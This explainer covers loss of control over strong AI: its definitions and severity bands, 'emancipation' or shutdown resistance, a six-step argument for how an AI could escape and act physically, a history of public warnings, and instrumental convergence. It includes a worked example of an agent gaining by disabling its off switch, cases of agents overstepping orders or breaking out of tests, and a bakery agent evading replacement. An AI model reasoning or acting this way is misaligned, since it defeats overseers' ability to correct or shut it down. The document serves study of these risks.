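# Loss of control over a strong AI that tries to free itself, and the danger of its power to act physically

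## What would it mean to lose control of a strong AI?

In writing on artificial intelligence (AI), loss of control means that AI systems act outside human direction and people have no clear way to regain control. Its severe forms remain hypothetical. People who fear it argue that an AI more capable than its makers might try to escape their control. They add that such a system would be dangerous in a way no human fugitive is, because software has no single body that can tire or be jailed. Sceptics reject different steps of this argument. In the second *International AI Safety Report*, written with advice from nominees of more than 30 countries and international organisations, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) report that some experts consider human extinction a plausible outcome. Others expect that AI will never gain the necessary abilities, or that monitoring will catch dangerous behaviour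 in time.

### Two meanings of "strong AI"

The term "strong AI" originally referred to the view that a computer running the right program literally understands things and has other mental states. Searle (1980), a philosopher at Berkeley, gave the view this name in *Minds, Brains, and Programs*. He accepted "weak AI", the view that computers are useful tools for studying the mind, but argued against strong AI with a thought experiment. A person who knows no Chinese sits in a room with a rule book written in English. Chinese symbols come in, and the person looks up which symbols to send back, eventually so well that readers outside think a native speaker wrote the answers. The person still understands no Chinese. Searle argued that a computer running a program has nothing the person lacks, so running a program cannot be enough for understanding. Critics answered that the whole room, including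 the rule book, might understand even if the person does not. Searle replied that the person could memorise the book, work outdoors and still understand nothing. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, in *The Chinese Room Argument*, ranks this among the best-known arguments in recent philosophy, and it has always had opponents.

Today "strong AI" usually describes ability. *Against Strong AI*, an essay hostile to the term, says the meaning changed because listeners mistakenly took "strong" and "weak" to describe how powerful the machines were rather than how bold the hypothesis was. In the newer sense, a strong AI matches or exceeds people at most intellectual tasks, which is roughly what engineers call artificial general intelligence (AGI). *A Definition of AGI* (2025) requires the range and skill of a well-educated adult, and scores systems from 0 to 100 per cent using tests that psychologists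 use on people. Whether any system of late 2026 qualifies depends on how one weighs excellent performance at some tasks against failure at others. Superintelligence is a higher level of ability, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom defined in 1997 as an intellect "much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field" (quoted by TerminalAwareness, Trenor and Kaj_Sotala in *Superintelligence*).

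Searle brought the older sense of "strong AI" into the debate about danger in his 2014 review of Bostrom's book on superintelligence, arguing that a machine without consciousness has no real motives and so cannot set out to destroy anyone. *Brooks and Searle on AI volition and timelines* (2015), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), counters with a reply by the computer scientist Stuart Russell. Russell's worry was "not spooky emergent consciousness but simply the ability to make high-quality decisions", where quality means success at an objective that people specified, perhaps badly. Even if Searle is right about minds, a program that behaves as if it wanted to stay on is as hard to turn off as one that truly wants to, so the fear of escape concerns strong AI in the sense of ability. Bengio and colleagues accordingly define the abilities that matter for loss of control,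 including deception, by a system's observable outputs and their effects, and assume nothing about consciousness.

### Agents, weights and instances

Unlike a chatbot, which answers questions, an AI agent pursues a goal by taking actions over many steps. It reads files, runs programs, fills in web forms, checks the result and tries again. The agent runs on a trained model, which is stored as a file of numbers called weights that anyone with access can copy. Each running copy of the model is called an instance, and many instances can run at once from the same weights. "Switching the AI off" can therefore mean ending one instance, ending all of them, or deleting every copy of the weights, and some of these are much harder than others.

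Agents have improved quickly. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, tracks the length of task that a model completes half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need. In March 2025 this was about an hour, mostly on software tasks. METR's *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026) puts public models at up to 27 hours on newer and harder tasks with checkable answers. Bengio and colleagues wrote in February 2026 that agents reliably failed at longer tasks and lost track of their progress, but that assessment is now partly out of date. In the summer of 2026, agents broke out of evaluations and reached real systems. Verma (2026), in *Containing AI Agents Is Not the Same as Controlling Them*, argues that the laboratories hurried to contain their agents while their ability to detect a loss of control lagged behind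 what the agents could do.

### What counts as losing control

Policy documents tend to describe control in terms of what an operator can do to a system. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI refers to people losing the ability "to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". Beyond that, definitions differ on important points, and an AI policy practitioner interviewed for *Signals in the Noise* (2026) called the concept "poorly defined to date".

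By Bengio and colleagues' definition, people have lost control when nobody controls a general-purpose AI system, or several of them, and getting control back is "either extremely costly or impossible". The previous edition of their report had said "no clear path to regaining control". Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), of the research organisation Apollo Research, objected in their Loss of Control Playbook that this phrase left unclear whether the definition covered cases where recovery is possible but extremely costly. The 2026 wording includes those cases.

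Bengio and colleagues also distinguish active from passive loss of control. In active loss, an AI system behaves in ways that undermine human control, for example by disabling a monitor or hiding what it does. In passive loss, people hand over so many decisions, out of trust or under pressure from competitors, that their oversight is no longer meaningful. Passive loss builds up through dependence, so there is no obvious moment when it happens. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) similarly distinguishes adversarial from accidental loss. It prescribes something like a circuit breaker for accidents and escalating measures for adversarial cases, where the system may be working against the response.

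Stix and colleagues distinguish three degrees of loss of control, based on severity (how many people suffer, and how badly) and persistence (how hard it is to interrupt the harm). The mildest, *deviation*, covers harm that people can stop at little cost. For example, a coding agent wiped a company's production database despite an order to change nothing, and OpenAI's Operator, an agent told only to find the cheapest option, bought it. *Bounded* loss of control does great damage, and people can contain it only with difficulty and probably at high cost. *Strict* loss of control is permanent and affects everyone, with human extinction as the standard example.

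Stix and colleagues arrived at these bands by reading 130 works, in which they found 40 loss-of-control scenarios, 12 of them concrete enough for a dollar estimate of the damage. Eight fell in the bounded band, and the other four, all extinctions, fell in the strict band. The least damaging of the twelve came to about $30 billion, far above the $1.4 billion or so (adjusted for inflation) at which the US government's national risk assessment treats a cyberattack on data as a national-level event. Stix and colleagues infer that deviation alone should not be called loss of control. The bands are useful, but there is little evidence for where their boundaries lie. People who write scenarios choose disasters, so the absence of small ones is weak evidence about what the term should cover. And because the same dollar estimate was used for both severity and persistence, the graph does not distinguish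 a brief catastrophe from a slow one. Stix and colleagues also left gradual disempowerment out of scope, so a world in which people live on but no longer decide anything has no clear place in the scheme.

None of this says what control is. Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026), in *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, think that the whole discussion suffers from the omission, and they start from the people rather than the machine. A person, a firm or humanity at large is in control, on their account, when it can set attainable goals that would not come about anyway, and can reliably achieve them. That takes four things:

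- the ability to choose goals and to change them later;
- a working loop of sensing, deciding and intervening;
- enough capacity to deal with whatever gets in the way, which they call requisite variety;
- parts whose own goals agree well enough with those of the whole.

An AI can damage any of these without taking charge of anything. For example, courts swamped with AI-generated fake evidence become worse at reaching sound verdicts, even though no machine has gained that ability. Chin and colleagues' view therefore differs from "control inversion", in which the AI comes to control its former controllers. Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues (2025) include control inversion among the views they collect in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control*. Chin and colleagues' view also implies that people can lose control to systems far below superintelligence, and that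 anyone claiming a loss of control has to state who lost it and at what level.

This definition is too broad to single out what would be new about a strong AI, since Chin and colleagues acknowledge that the potential for such losses has existed for a long time. The wording of Bengio and colleagues better fits the narrower fear of an escaping machine. However, Chin and colleagues do expose a jump that the narrower literature often makes, from an AI slipping its operator's control to humanity losing the ability to steer its own affairs. Several further things have to be true before the first brings about the second.

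### Emancipation and three things it is not

Emancipation is an AI's effort to free itself from human direction, correction or shutdown. The term does not imply that the AI is conscious or has rights. Emancipation falls under active loss of control, and its clearest form is shutdown resistance, which is any action by an AI system that prevents or delays its shutdown. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) similarly limits its subject to active loss of control that no human intended, and uses the phrase "loss of control from power-seeking AI".

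Suppose a bakery has an AI agent order its flour and butter and pay the suppliers. If the agent misreads a stock sheet and orders ten times too much flour, that is a malfunction, and the owner can fix it by cancelling the order and correcting the sheet. If an employee tells the agent to pay invoices from a company that does not exist, that is misuse. The agent is under the wrong person's control, and the owner's problem is the employee. Or the agent may work well for six years, until nobody at the bakery knows the suppliers or the prices any more. The owner can still switch it off but could not open the shop the next morning. This is gradual over-reliance, a small case of passive loss.

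In emancipation, by contrast, the agent acts against the owner's power to stop it. Suppose the owner decides to replace the agent, whose goal is to keep the shelves full. Without being told to, the agent has already opened a second account on the suppliers' website, and it keeps ordering from there after the owner closes the first. Staying in operation is an instrumental goal here, meaning one the agent pursues because it helps with another goal.

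Real cases will be less clear than the bakery example. Bengio and colleagues point out that a person might deliberately build or instruct an AI to undermine control, out of malice or because they believe machines should be free of it. This starts as misuse, and also becomes emancipation if the system then escapes the control of the person who released it. It can also be hard to tell at first whether an agent that ignores a stop command is resisting it or has failed to process it.

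An AI system that people have lost control of and that acts against its operators' intentions is often called a rogue AI. *AI Agents Are Not Going "Rogue"* (Techdirt, 2026) criticizes the word as an anthropomorphism that suits clickbait headlines and obscures more important issues. This is a fair complaint about tone, since "rogue" suggests a character with a grudge, but the definition depends only on how the system behaves and whether people control it.

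### The argument in six steps

Set out in full, the case that a strong AI could escape and do lasting damage runs as follows.

1. People build a strong AI, and perhaps later a superintelligence.
2. The AI seeks to escape human direction.
3. It lacks the limits of a human body. Its weights can sit in many places, many instances can work at once, and no single arrest or injury ends its activity.
4. It can act physically. Physical execution capacity is the ability to cause changes in the material world, either through machines or through people whom the AI pays, persuades or deceives. The machine route needs actuators, devices such as motors, valves and robot arms that turn a signal into physical action. Many of these sit in cyber-physical systems, meaning machinery controlled by networked computers, such as power grids, cars and robots.
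5. It can sustain itself. Self-sufficiency is the ability of AI systems to maintain their own power, chips and machines without human labour.
6. People cannot stop it, because they notice too late, cannot find every copy, or cannot bear the cost of shutting down what it runs on.

Some researchers build a similar dependence of one condition on another into their measurements. *A Behavioural Framework for Predicting and Understanding Loss of Control* (2026) tests models on 29 tasks, groups the results into three factors and multiplies them:

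loss-of-control score = misaligned motives × operational capabilities × weakened control

Because the score is a product, it is zero if any factor is zero, and three factors of one half give only one eighth. Bengio and colleagues likewise require three conditions: sufficient capabilities, a propensity to use them harmfully, and a deployment that gives the system an opening. The opening depends on how critical the surrounding systems are, what the AI can reach and what it has permission to do, so an agent that balances a power grid has a much larger opening than a bakery's ordering agent. Multiplying the factors can mislead, though, if readers treat them as independent. An AI good enough at planning and persuasion to recruit human helpers in step 4 is also harder to stop in step 6, so doubt about one step weakens the whole argument less than it would if the steps were unrelated.

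Serious harm does not require all six steps. The AI must be capable in the relevant areas, but it need not be a strong AI in every area. Step 2 is necessary for harm that comes from emancipation rather than from a malfunction or a criminal. Deaths and physical destruction require step 4, but a large financial loss can happen entirely inside computers. Step 6 need only be temporary. Serious harm can occur if people fail to stop the system in time, and they may have only hours when hospitals or power supplies are affected. Step 3 is not necessary, but it increases the speed and scale of everything else.

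For loss of control to be permanent, people must also be unable to stop the AI at any later date. Self-sufficiency matters because if an AI depends on power stations and chip factories run by people, they can stop it by withholding power and chips, as long as they are free to do so. They might be coerced, or might not know whom they were working for, and then their labour could substitute for step 5 for as long as the coercion or deception lasted. Harm can be permanent even if the loss of control is not, since an AI that ran out of electricity after a week could already have killed people.

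## Who has warned of this, and what did they say?

Public warnings that machines might escape human control are about as old as the electronic computer. The first came from mathematicians who had worked on early computers, and many of the latest come from AI developers. Some of those who gave warnings worried that machines would be cleverer than people, others that they would be too fast for people to correct, and a few that people would come to depend on them.

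### The mathematicians, 1951 to 1967

Alan Turing, the British mathematician who laid the theoretical foundations of computing, raised the subject twice on BBC radio in 1951. In *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory* (Turing, 1951), he said that thinking machines would soon outstrip "our feeble powers", and that people would at some stage have to "expect the machines to take control". He added that the machines would not die and could sharpen their wits by talking to each other. In the other talk, quoted in *Is There Danger Ahead With AI?* (Wilks, 2019), he said that people might keep the machines subservient by "turning off the power at strategic moments", but that the species would still "feel greatly humbled", so part of his concern was a loss of human standing that would follow even if the switch worked.

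Norbert Wiener, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), argued in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960) that a machine could escape control by being faster than people, even if it was not more intelligent. He reasoned that an operator has to find out what a machine is doing before deciding to stop it. If the machine works faster than the operator can follow, "we may not know, until too late, when to turn it off". In his example, a bottle factory programmed to maximise output could bankrupt its owner with unsold bottles before he learned that he should have halted production six months earlier.

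Wiener had some evidence that programs could outperform the people who wrote them. Checkers programs that adjusted their play by studying past games could beat their programmers after 10 to 20 hours of practice. He expected people to use learning machines to decide when to launch weapons, and thought that a machine trained on a war game with badly chosen rules might win on points while destroying the country it served. He also wrote that "Complete subservience and complete intelligence do not go together," comparing intelligent machines to slaves, whose owners want them both clever and obedient.

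*New warnings about the risks of AI to humanity*, an Associated Press article (Veiga, 2026), summarises Wiener as warning that machines would seek their own objectives and people could not stop them. This makes him sound closer than he was to the modern fear of machines freeing themselves. The bottle factory in his example pursues exactly the objective its owner gave it. Wiener advised making sure, before starting a machine too fast to interrupt, that its purpose is the one people really want.

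I. J. Good, a statistician who broke German codes with Turing during the Second World War, proposed the idea of runaway improvement in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He imagined a machine that far surpasses any person at every intellectual activity. Since designing machines is one of those activities, it could design a better machine, which could design a better one still. Good called this an "intelligence explosion". He wrote that the first such machine would be the last invention people need ever make, "provided that the machine is docile enough" to tell them how to keep it under control.

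Good was arguing for building the machine. Barrat, in *Why a superintelligent machine may be the last thing we ever invent*, points out that people who quote the passage usually leave out both the proviso that the machine be docile and the essay's opening sentence, in which Good wrote that human survival depended on building an ultraintelligent machine early. By 1998 Good had changed his mind. In a third-person biographical note for an award that year, he wrote that he suspected "survival" should be "extinction". He now thought international competition would prevent people from stopping the machines from taking over. He had originally thought such a machine would more likely than not be built in the twentieth century, which did not happen.

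Ray Solomonoff, another pioneer of the field, wrote in 1967 that he expected machine intelligence to arrive so suddenly that people would go from having no practical experience of it to facing all its dangers within about a month. Dowe quotes this warning in *Is Stephen Hawking right to worry about artificial intelligence?* as an early version of the one that made headlines in 2014.

### Musk, Hawking and Gates, 2014 and 2015

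Elon Musk, who runs Tesla and SpaceX, gave his best-known warning while answering an audience question at an MIT symposium in October 2014. He guessed that AI was humanity's biggest existential threat and said that "we're summoning the demon", according to the transcript in The Daily Dot's *Elon Musk compares artificial intelligence research to 'summoning the demon'*. He was warning about overconfidence, and referred to stories in which a man with a pentagram and holy water is sure he can control the demon but turns out to be wrong. Musk asked for national and perhaps international regulation, and had already compared AI to nuclear weapons on Twitter, according to Kedmey (2014) in *Elon Musk warns artificial intelligence is like 'summoning the demon'*. He did not explain how an AI would get free or what it would do next.

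The physicist Stephen Hawking gave a reason that December, when the BBC asked him about new software that helped him speak by predicting his next words. Full artificial intelligence "could spell the end of the human race", he said, because it would redesign itself at an ever-increasing rate. Humans, "limited by slow biological evolution, couldn't compete, and would be superseded". His argument adds a comparison with biological evolution to Good's intelligence explosion. The comparison is a little unfair to people, who improve their tools and institutions much faster than their genes change. But a person cannot rebuild a brain to think faster, so the contrast still matters if an AI can improve itself without waiting for human engineers.

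The BBC's *Stephen Hawking warns artificial intelligence could end mankind* also carried a reply from Rollo Carpenter, the creator of the chatbot Cleverbot. Carpenter believed people would stay in charge of the technology "for a decently long time". But he thought nobody could know whether a machine cleverer than people would help them, ignore them or destroy them, though he was betting that it would help.

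Dowe, a computer scientist at Monash University, shared Hawking's concern but focused on more ordinary failures. People already delegated air traffic control, guided missiles and mining trucks to machines, and faults in such systems can do great damage without any machine intending it. Some systems might be so fast, and their parts so small, that people would struggle to repair them or even turn them off. Of the worries from this period, his is the closest to passive loss of control.

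Bill Gates, the co-founder of Microsoft, gave his view on 28 January 2015, when a Reddit user asked him how much of a threat superintelligence would be. According to Quartz's *Bill Gates joins Elon Musk and Stephen Hawking*, he said that machines would first do many jobs for people without being superintelligent, which would be good if managed well. A few decades later, he said, their intelligence would be strong enough to worry about. He agreed with Musk and did not "understand why some people are not concerned". Days earlier, the senior Microsoft researcher Eric Horvitz had said that he "fundamentally" did not believe AI posed any great risk, according to The Week's *Bill Gates*.

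Horvitz had nevertheless signed the open letter that news reports of the time often mentioned together with these warnings. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with catastrophic risks, published it in January 2015 after a conference in Puerto Rico. The first signers included over 70 scientists and researchers, according to *Open Letter for Robust AI Research* (2015), a notice from CSER, a Cambridge research centre that studies existential risk. More than 11,000 people have now signed. The letter, *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2015), is mildly worded. The signers ask for research into avoiding "potential pitfalls" and write that "our AI systems must do what we want them to do", but they do not mention extinction, escape or superintelligence.

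Signing the letter showed support for safety research, which explains how Hawking and Musk could sign it alongside Yann LeCun and Jensen Huang. LeCun was then head of AI research at Facebook and later became a prominent critic of the fear of losing control of AI. Huang's company, Nvidia, sells the chips that AI runs on. Musk then gave $10 million for research grants, according to Stop Killer Robots, a campaign against autonomous weapons.

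### Hinton, Bengio and the later statements

In May 2023 Geoffrey Hinton, who had shared the Turing Award, computing's highest prize, for work on the neural networks that underlie modern AI, joined those warning of this danger. He left Google at 75, partly because of his age and partly, according to AP's *'Godfather of AI' leaves Google, warns of tech's dangers* (2023), so that he could speak more freely. He used to think that machines cleverer than people were "30 to 50 years or even longer away", but DW's *AI 'godfather' quits Google and voices fears about the field* quotes him as saying he no longer thinks so.

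In *Why neural net pioneer Geoffrey Hinton is sounding the alarm on AI*, Brown describes how Hinton explained himself at a conference a few days later. Hinton expected that AI systems able to set their own subgoals would soon find control useful, "because it helps you achieve other goals". He thought they would not need to operate machinery themselves, because an AI much cleverer than people would be very good at manipulating them and could "get us to pull levers" it could not reach. It might keep people around for a time "to keep the power stations running". He also thought copies of a model have an advantage over human minds because they can share what each one learns.

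Hinton had no remedy. He thought stopping development might be rational but that competition between companies and between countries made it unlikely, much as Good had concluded in 1998. His one hopeful remark was that everybody faces the same danger and so has a reason to cooperate.

Yoshua Bengio, who shared the award with Hinton, published an essay called *How Rogue AIs May Arise* the same month. He argued that a computer able to learn as well as a person would surpass people because of its technical advantages, and that if it acted on its own goals, it could be dangerous unless those goals strictly included human wellbeing. Bengio then changed the direction of his work, and in 2025 he launched LawZero, a non-profit laboratory that tries to build AI that can answer questions and make predictions without pursuing goals of its own.

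Two open letters appeared in spring 2023. The first called for a pause of at least six months in training the most powerful systems, and Brown counted more than 27,000 signatures in May. The second, released by the Center for AI Safety on 30 May, was a single sentence. It said that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", alongside risks such as pandemics and nuclear war. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) lists Hinton and Bengio among the signers, together with the heads of the three leading laboratories: Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic. No leader from Meta signed. LeCun, who worked there, thought that an AI would have no drive to dominate unless people built one into it.

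The one-sentence statement made broad agreement possible because it did not require signers to say how extinction might happen. People who feared a terrorist with an AI-designed disease could sign it as readily as people who feared an AI escaping human control.

The Future of Life Institute's Statement on Superintelligence, published in October 2025, went much further, calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is "broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably" and strong public support. By late 2026 the institute counted about 134,000 signatures. Hinton and Bengio signed this one too. Altman, Hassabis and Amodei had been willing to call reducing the risk of extinction a global priority, but they were not among the first to sign this call for a ban, which would have stopped the work their companies do.

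### The warnings of 2026

Chinese president Xi Jinping stressed the need to keep AI "always under human control" at the World AI Conference in Shanghai on 17 July 2026, according to Xinhua's *Xi offers four observations on AI development, governance* (2026). *Xi says AI presents opportunities, governance challenges* (马, 2026) reports that he also asked how people can get along with thinking machines and stay secure when algorithms take part in decisions. Veiga describes his remarks as a warning about AI "evading human control", but Xi does not say in either Chinese account that a machine might try to escape, and he seems to have worried more about what people hand over to AI.

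Xi's remark also had a diplomatic purpose. He objected to countries stretching national security to cover AI, and called for more open-source sharing and a strong role for the United Nations. Ma (2026), in *Xi Jinping warns against creating 'new historical injustices' in AI era*, saw his appearance as a sign that Beijing now treats AI as a central part of its geopolitical strategy. A country that wants fewer restrictions on its access to technology has reason to present itself as responsible. Still, Xi's words publicly commit the Chinese government to the principle that people should stay in control.

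Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic on 9 September 2026, after three years at OpenAI and Anthropic working on pretraining, the first and largest stage of training a model. He wrote that both companies were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". He warned that there would soon be systems able to hack anything and to "acquire real power and resources".

Reports differ on who gave the estimate of extinction risk. Veiga says Coxon put the chance that AI causes human extinction within a decade at 10 per cent. Tom's Hardware's *More than 10% chance AI 'could kill all humans'* attributes a figure of more than 10 per cent to Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher who was still at Anthropic and who added that the company was "trying its best". Both men may have given similar numbers, in which case two colleagues saw about the same danger but drew opposite conclusions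 about whether to stay.

Three days after Coxon's resignation, his former chief executive, Amodei, said that a swarm of AI agents might be able to take over the internet within six months to a year unless companies spent more time on safeguards. He asked the industry to slow down, and he set out a plan for companies and governments. Two months earlier, Anthropic and OpenAI had disclosed that their models had broken into other organisations' systems during testing. Amodei's warning is unusual among those from well-known figures because it includes both a target and a timeframe.

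President Donald Trump at first rejected such warnings, and though he later accepted that AI posed some danger, his view on regulation changed much less. On 13 September, Veiga reports, Trump played down the need for his administration to check AI development but accepted that some regulation was necessary. The next day he called the fear that AI would destroy humanity a "hoax", as the Associated Press reported in *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax'* (September 2026). In October he announced a government task force on AI, and in early November he said "I don't mind guardrails", provided they did not leave the United States far behind China, according to Reuters in *Trump says AI risks can be managed* (November 2026). Two weeks later he told foreign leaders that AI's "bad elements" needed careful management but that his government opposed "any form of robust regulation", according to Bloomberg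 in *Trump warns against robust regulations* (November 2026).

Later that month AI leaders argued about a different way of losing control, in which people hand decisions to AI. Axios reported, in *Scoop: AI leaders clash over surrendering human free will* (November 2026), that some Anthropic employees thought humanity would do this with superintelligent AI, and in many cases should. It also cited Amodei's past remarks about turning life-critical decisions over to AI. Altman and Alexandr Wang, Meta's head of AI, both said people should stay in charge, without naming Anthropic.

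Amodei replied that it was "absurd" to suggest he favoured surrendering human free will, as Newsweek reported in *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (November 2026). He said an AI that drives a car is completing a task, which is different from governing society. Axios stood by its story. The worry in this argument is that people will come to depend on AI, not that an AI will escape. Amodei's distinction leaves open how many separate tasks people could delegate before the machines were in effect governing.

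### How few of the warnings involve robots

Robots play a small part in these warnings, even though newspapers often illustrate them with pictures from the *Terminator* films.

| Who and when | Main worry | Role of physical machines |
|---|---|---|
| Turing, 1951 | Intelligence | None |
| Wiener, 1960 | Speed | Automated factories and weapons |
| Good, 1965 | Intelligence that improves itself | None in the warning |
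| Musk, 2014 | Overconfidence about control | None |
| Hawking, 2014 | Speed of self-improvement | None |
| Gates, 2015 | Intelligence | Useful at first, doing people's jobs |
| Open letter, 2015 | Reliability of AI systems | None in the warning |
| Hinton, 2023 | Intelligence used to manipulate people | People pull the levers |
| Bengio, 2023 | Intelligence joined to harmful goals | Not central |
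| Statement on AI Risk, 2023 | Extinction, by any cause | None |
| Statement on Superintelligence, 2025 | Intelligence | None |
| Xi, 2026 | Dependence and control | None |
| Coxon, 2026 | Intelligence, power and resources | None |
| Amodei, 2026 | Many agents acting together online | None |

Most of these warnings don't explain how a machine that thinks better than people would bring about the end of the human race. Hawking said that people would be "superseded" without saying how software would do it. Hinton gave the clearest answer in this group, that an AI could persuade people to act for it. He also mentioned "robot soldiers" in 2023, but as something that malicious people want to build. Wiener is the main exception, and his machines are dangerous because people have already connected them to a factory or a weapon.

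Musk went on to develop a humanoid robot, later called Optimus. When he presented the plans at a Tesla event in August 2021, he told the audience that a person would be able to outrun it and most likely overpower it. In an interview at the TED conference the following April, he suggested putting a chip in each robot that nobody could update remotely, so that the robot would stop whenever someone told it to. Both are safeguards against a machine that its owner no longer controls. In October 2025 he told Tesla's investors that he did not want to build a "robot army" unless he kept a strong influence over it. He was talking about his voting rights in the company, so he was worried that other shareholders might remove him.

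Elon Musk signed the 2023 letter asking for a pause and founded an AI company, xAI, in the same year. People who believe a technology is dangerous sometimes decide they had better build it themselves, and Anthropic's founders reasoned similarly. Their warnings can be sincere and still be a poor guide to what they will do.

### Do the warnings serve the people who make them?

Critics have said for years that AI companies profit from frightening people. Andrew Ng, who co-founded Google's deep-learning research team, told the *Australian Financial Review* in October 2023 that some large technology companies were spreading fear of extinction because they would rather not compete with free, open-source AI. Heavy regulation would hurt small rivals most. The same month, LeCun accused Altman, Hassabis and Amodei of corporate lobbying. In October 2025 David Sacks, then the White House's adviser on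 AI, wrote that Anthropic was running "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". Critics also say that a company advertises its product by calling it powerful enough to end the world.

The charge has some force against Amodei. The slowdown he asked for would have cost Anthropic money, but it would also have held back competitors while Anthropic was among the leaders. Two months later the company went public in the largest IPO on record, according to the Associated Press (*Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever*, November 2026). But telling investors that the industry's products might take over the internet also risked putting them off.

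It is much weaker against the others. Turing, Wiener and Good had no AI products to sell. Hinton gave up a job at Google, though he did not accuse the company of wrongdoing, and Coxon gave up one at Anthropic. People usually deserve more belief when they give something up to speak. The sceptics have interests as well. When LeCun dismissed the fear, he worked for Meta, which was giving away its models and stood to lose from limits on open-source AI. Sacks and Trump spoke for a government that wanted to stay ahead of China. A speaker's interests are a reason to check the argument more carefully, but they cannot show that it is wrong.

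The speakers' expertise should be weighed with the same care. Hawking's knowledge of black holes gave him no special insight into software, and Gates mostly said that he agreed with Musk. Hinton and Bengio understand how neural networks learn as well as anyone alive, which qualifies them to judge how quickly the systems are improving. Hinton's change of mind on this is real evidence because it went against what he had long believed. But knowing neural networks does not make them experts on power grids, armies or how governments respond in a crisis, and nobody has experience of a superintelligence. Brilliant insiders can also get the timing wrong, as Good did with his forecast for the twentieth century.

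Hinton and Bengio signed the 2015 letter, the 2023 statement and the 2025 statement, and many other signers know and influence each other, so the long lists of signatures are weaker evidence than the same number of independent judgements would be. They do show that people who know AI well share the fear, contrary to a common reply to Hawking and Musk that only people who knew little about AI were afraid.

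Amodei's warning is more useful than most because it makes a prediction that can be checked. His window for a takeover of the internet runs from about March to September 2027, but he made the danger conditional on companies failing to improve their safeguards. If nothing happens, his supporters can credit the safeguards and his critics can say there was never any danger, so that outcome would settle little unless outsiders could see what the safeguards had stopped.

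## Why would an AI try to free itself?

Most people who expect an AI to resist control think it would do so as a means to its other goals, not out of resentment of its operators or a desire for freedom. Whatever goal an AI agent has, it is usually more likely to reach it if it stays switched on, keeps the same goal and gains more resources. An agent that chooses its means well might therefore resist shutdown and correction even if nobody programmed it to value its own survival.

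### The same means for many ends

*The Basic AI Drives* (Omohundro, 2007) argues that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design would have certain "drives", meaning tendencies that will be present unless someone explicitly counteracts them. Its example is a robot that plays chess. The robot can't play if it is switched off, so shutdown is among the worst outcomes by its own scoring. More computing power would improve its play, and its goal gives it no particular reason to avoid using other people's computers. In *AGI-08 Talk*, Omohundro (2009) compared a chess robot designed without great care to "a human sociopath obsessed with playing chess".

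Real chess programs have outplayed the best people for decades, and none has resisted being turned off. They choose among moves on a board, and their calculations don't include the computer or its off switch. Skill alone is therefore not enough for the argument to apply. The system must also be able to work out how events in the world, including its own shutdown, would affect its goal.

Nick Bostrom gave the idea its usual name, instrumental convergence. In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) argues that some instrumental goals make an agent more likely to achieve a wide range of final goals in a wide range of situations, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. He lists survival, keeping one's final goals, greater intelligence, better technology and more resources. He dislikes the word "drive" because it suggests an inner urge. He notes that people have no drive to fill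 in their tax returns, but most do it because failing to do so would cause trouble that interferes with their other aims.

Bostrom thinks that keeping its goal matters more to a software agent than survival. An agent that can copy itself loses little when one instance stops, as long as another carries on with the same goal. If someone changes the goal, however, the system will work towards something else. By this reasoning, an AI might accept the shutdown of an instance but still resist retraining.

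Bostrom combines this with the orthogonality thesis, that more or less any level of intelligence could go with more or less any final goal. A superintelligence's only goal could be to calculate the digits of pi. This is a claim about logical possibility and doesn't predict which goals engineers would actually produce. MIRI's *The Problem* (2024) goes much further, stating that a superintelligence is very likely to behave as if it has goals and very likely to pursue the wrong ones.

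### When resisting shutdown pays

Suppose an agent gets 10 points for finishing a task and nothing if it fails. There is a 30% chance that its operators will shut it down first. It could disable the off switch, but the time and effort would reduce its score by 1 point.

- If it leaves the switch alone, it can expect 0.7 × 10 = 7 points.
- If it disables the switch, it is sure to finish and gets 10 − 1 = 9 points.

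Suppose an agent gets 10 points for finishing a task and none if it is shut down first, which has a 30% chance of happening. Leaving the off switch alone gives it an expected score of 7. If the penalty for disabling the switch is less than 3 points, the agent scores higher by disabling it, even though it gets no points for survival. With a penalty of 4 points, it would score only 6, so it leaves the switch alone. In general, the agent disables the switch when the penalty is smaller than the chance of shutdown multiplied by the value of the task. For a task worth 100 points the threshold would be 30, so a penalty that deters an agent on a small task may fail to deter it on a large one.

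The agent leaves the switch alone when disabling it would lose 4 points, but because it has not accepted its operators' authority, it will disable the switch if it later finds a way that loses only 2. Someone who watched the agent only while it stood to lose 4 points would see perfect obedience. Bostrom warns that an agent that cooperates for instrumental reasons could turn on people as soon as its situation changes.

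The example also assumes that shutdown is worth nothing to the agent. Designers could award points for accepting it, but the amount is hard to get right. If they award too little, the agent still gains by resisting, and if they award too much, it gains by getting itself switched off. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) reports that when Soares and colleagues earlier tried to adjust an agent's goal in this way, they could at best make it indifferent between disabling the switch and switching itself off.

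### What the power-seeking theorems prove

The numbers above are invented, and different numbers would give different answers. *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) examines what holds across all the goals an agent might have. It uses Markov decision processes, a standard model in which an agent moves between a finite number of states and each action leads to the next state with fixed probabilities. A reward function gives every state a score, and an optimal policy is a rule for choosing actions that earns as much reward as possible.

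Turner and colleagues define the power of a state, roughly, as the best result an agent can get from that state onward, averaged over many reward functions. Suppose each state's reward is a random number between 0 and 1. An agent that has shut down stays in one state forever, and the average reward there is 1/2. An agent that can choose which of two states to settle in gets the higher of two random numbers, which averages 2/3, so it has more power, whatever its goal turns out to be.

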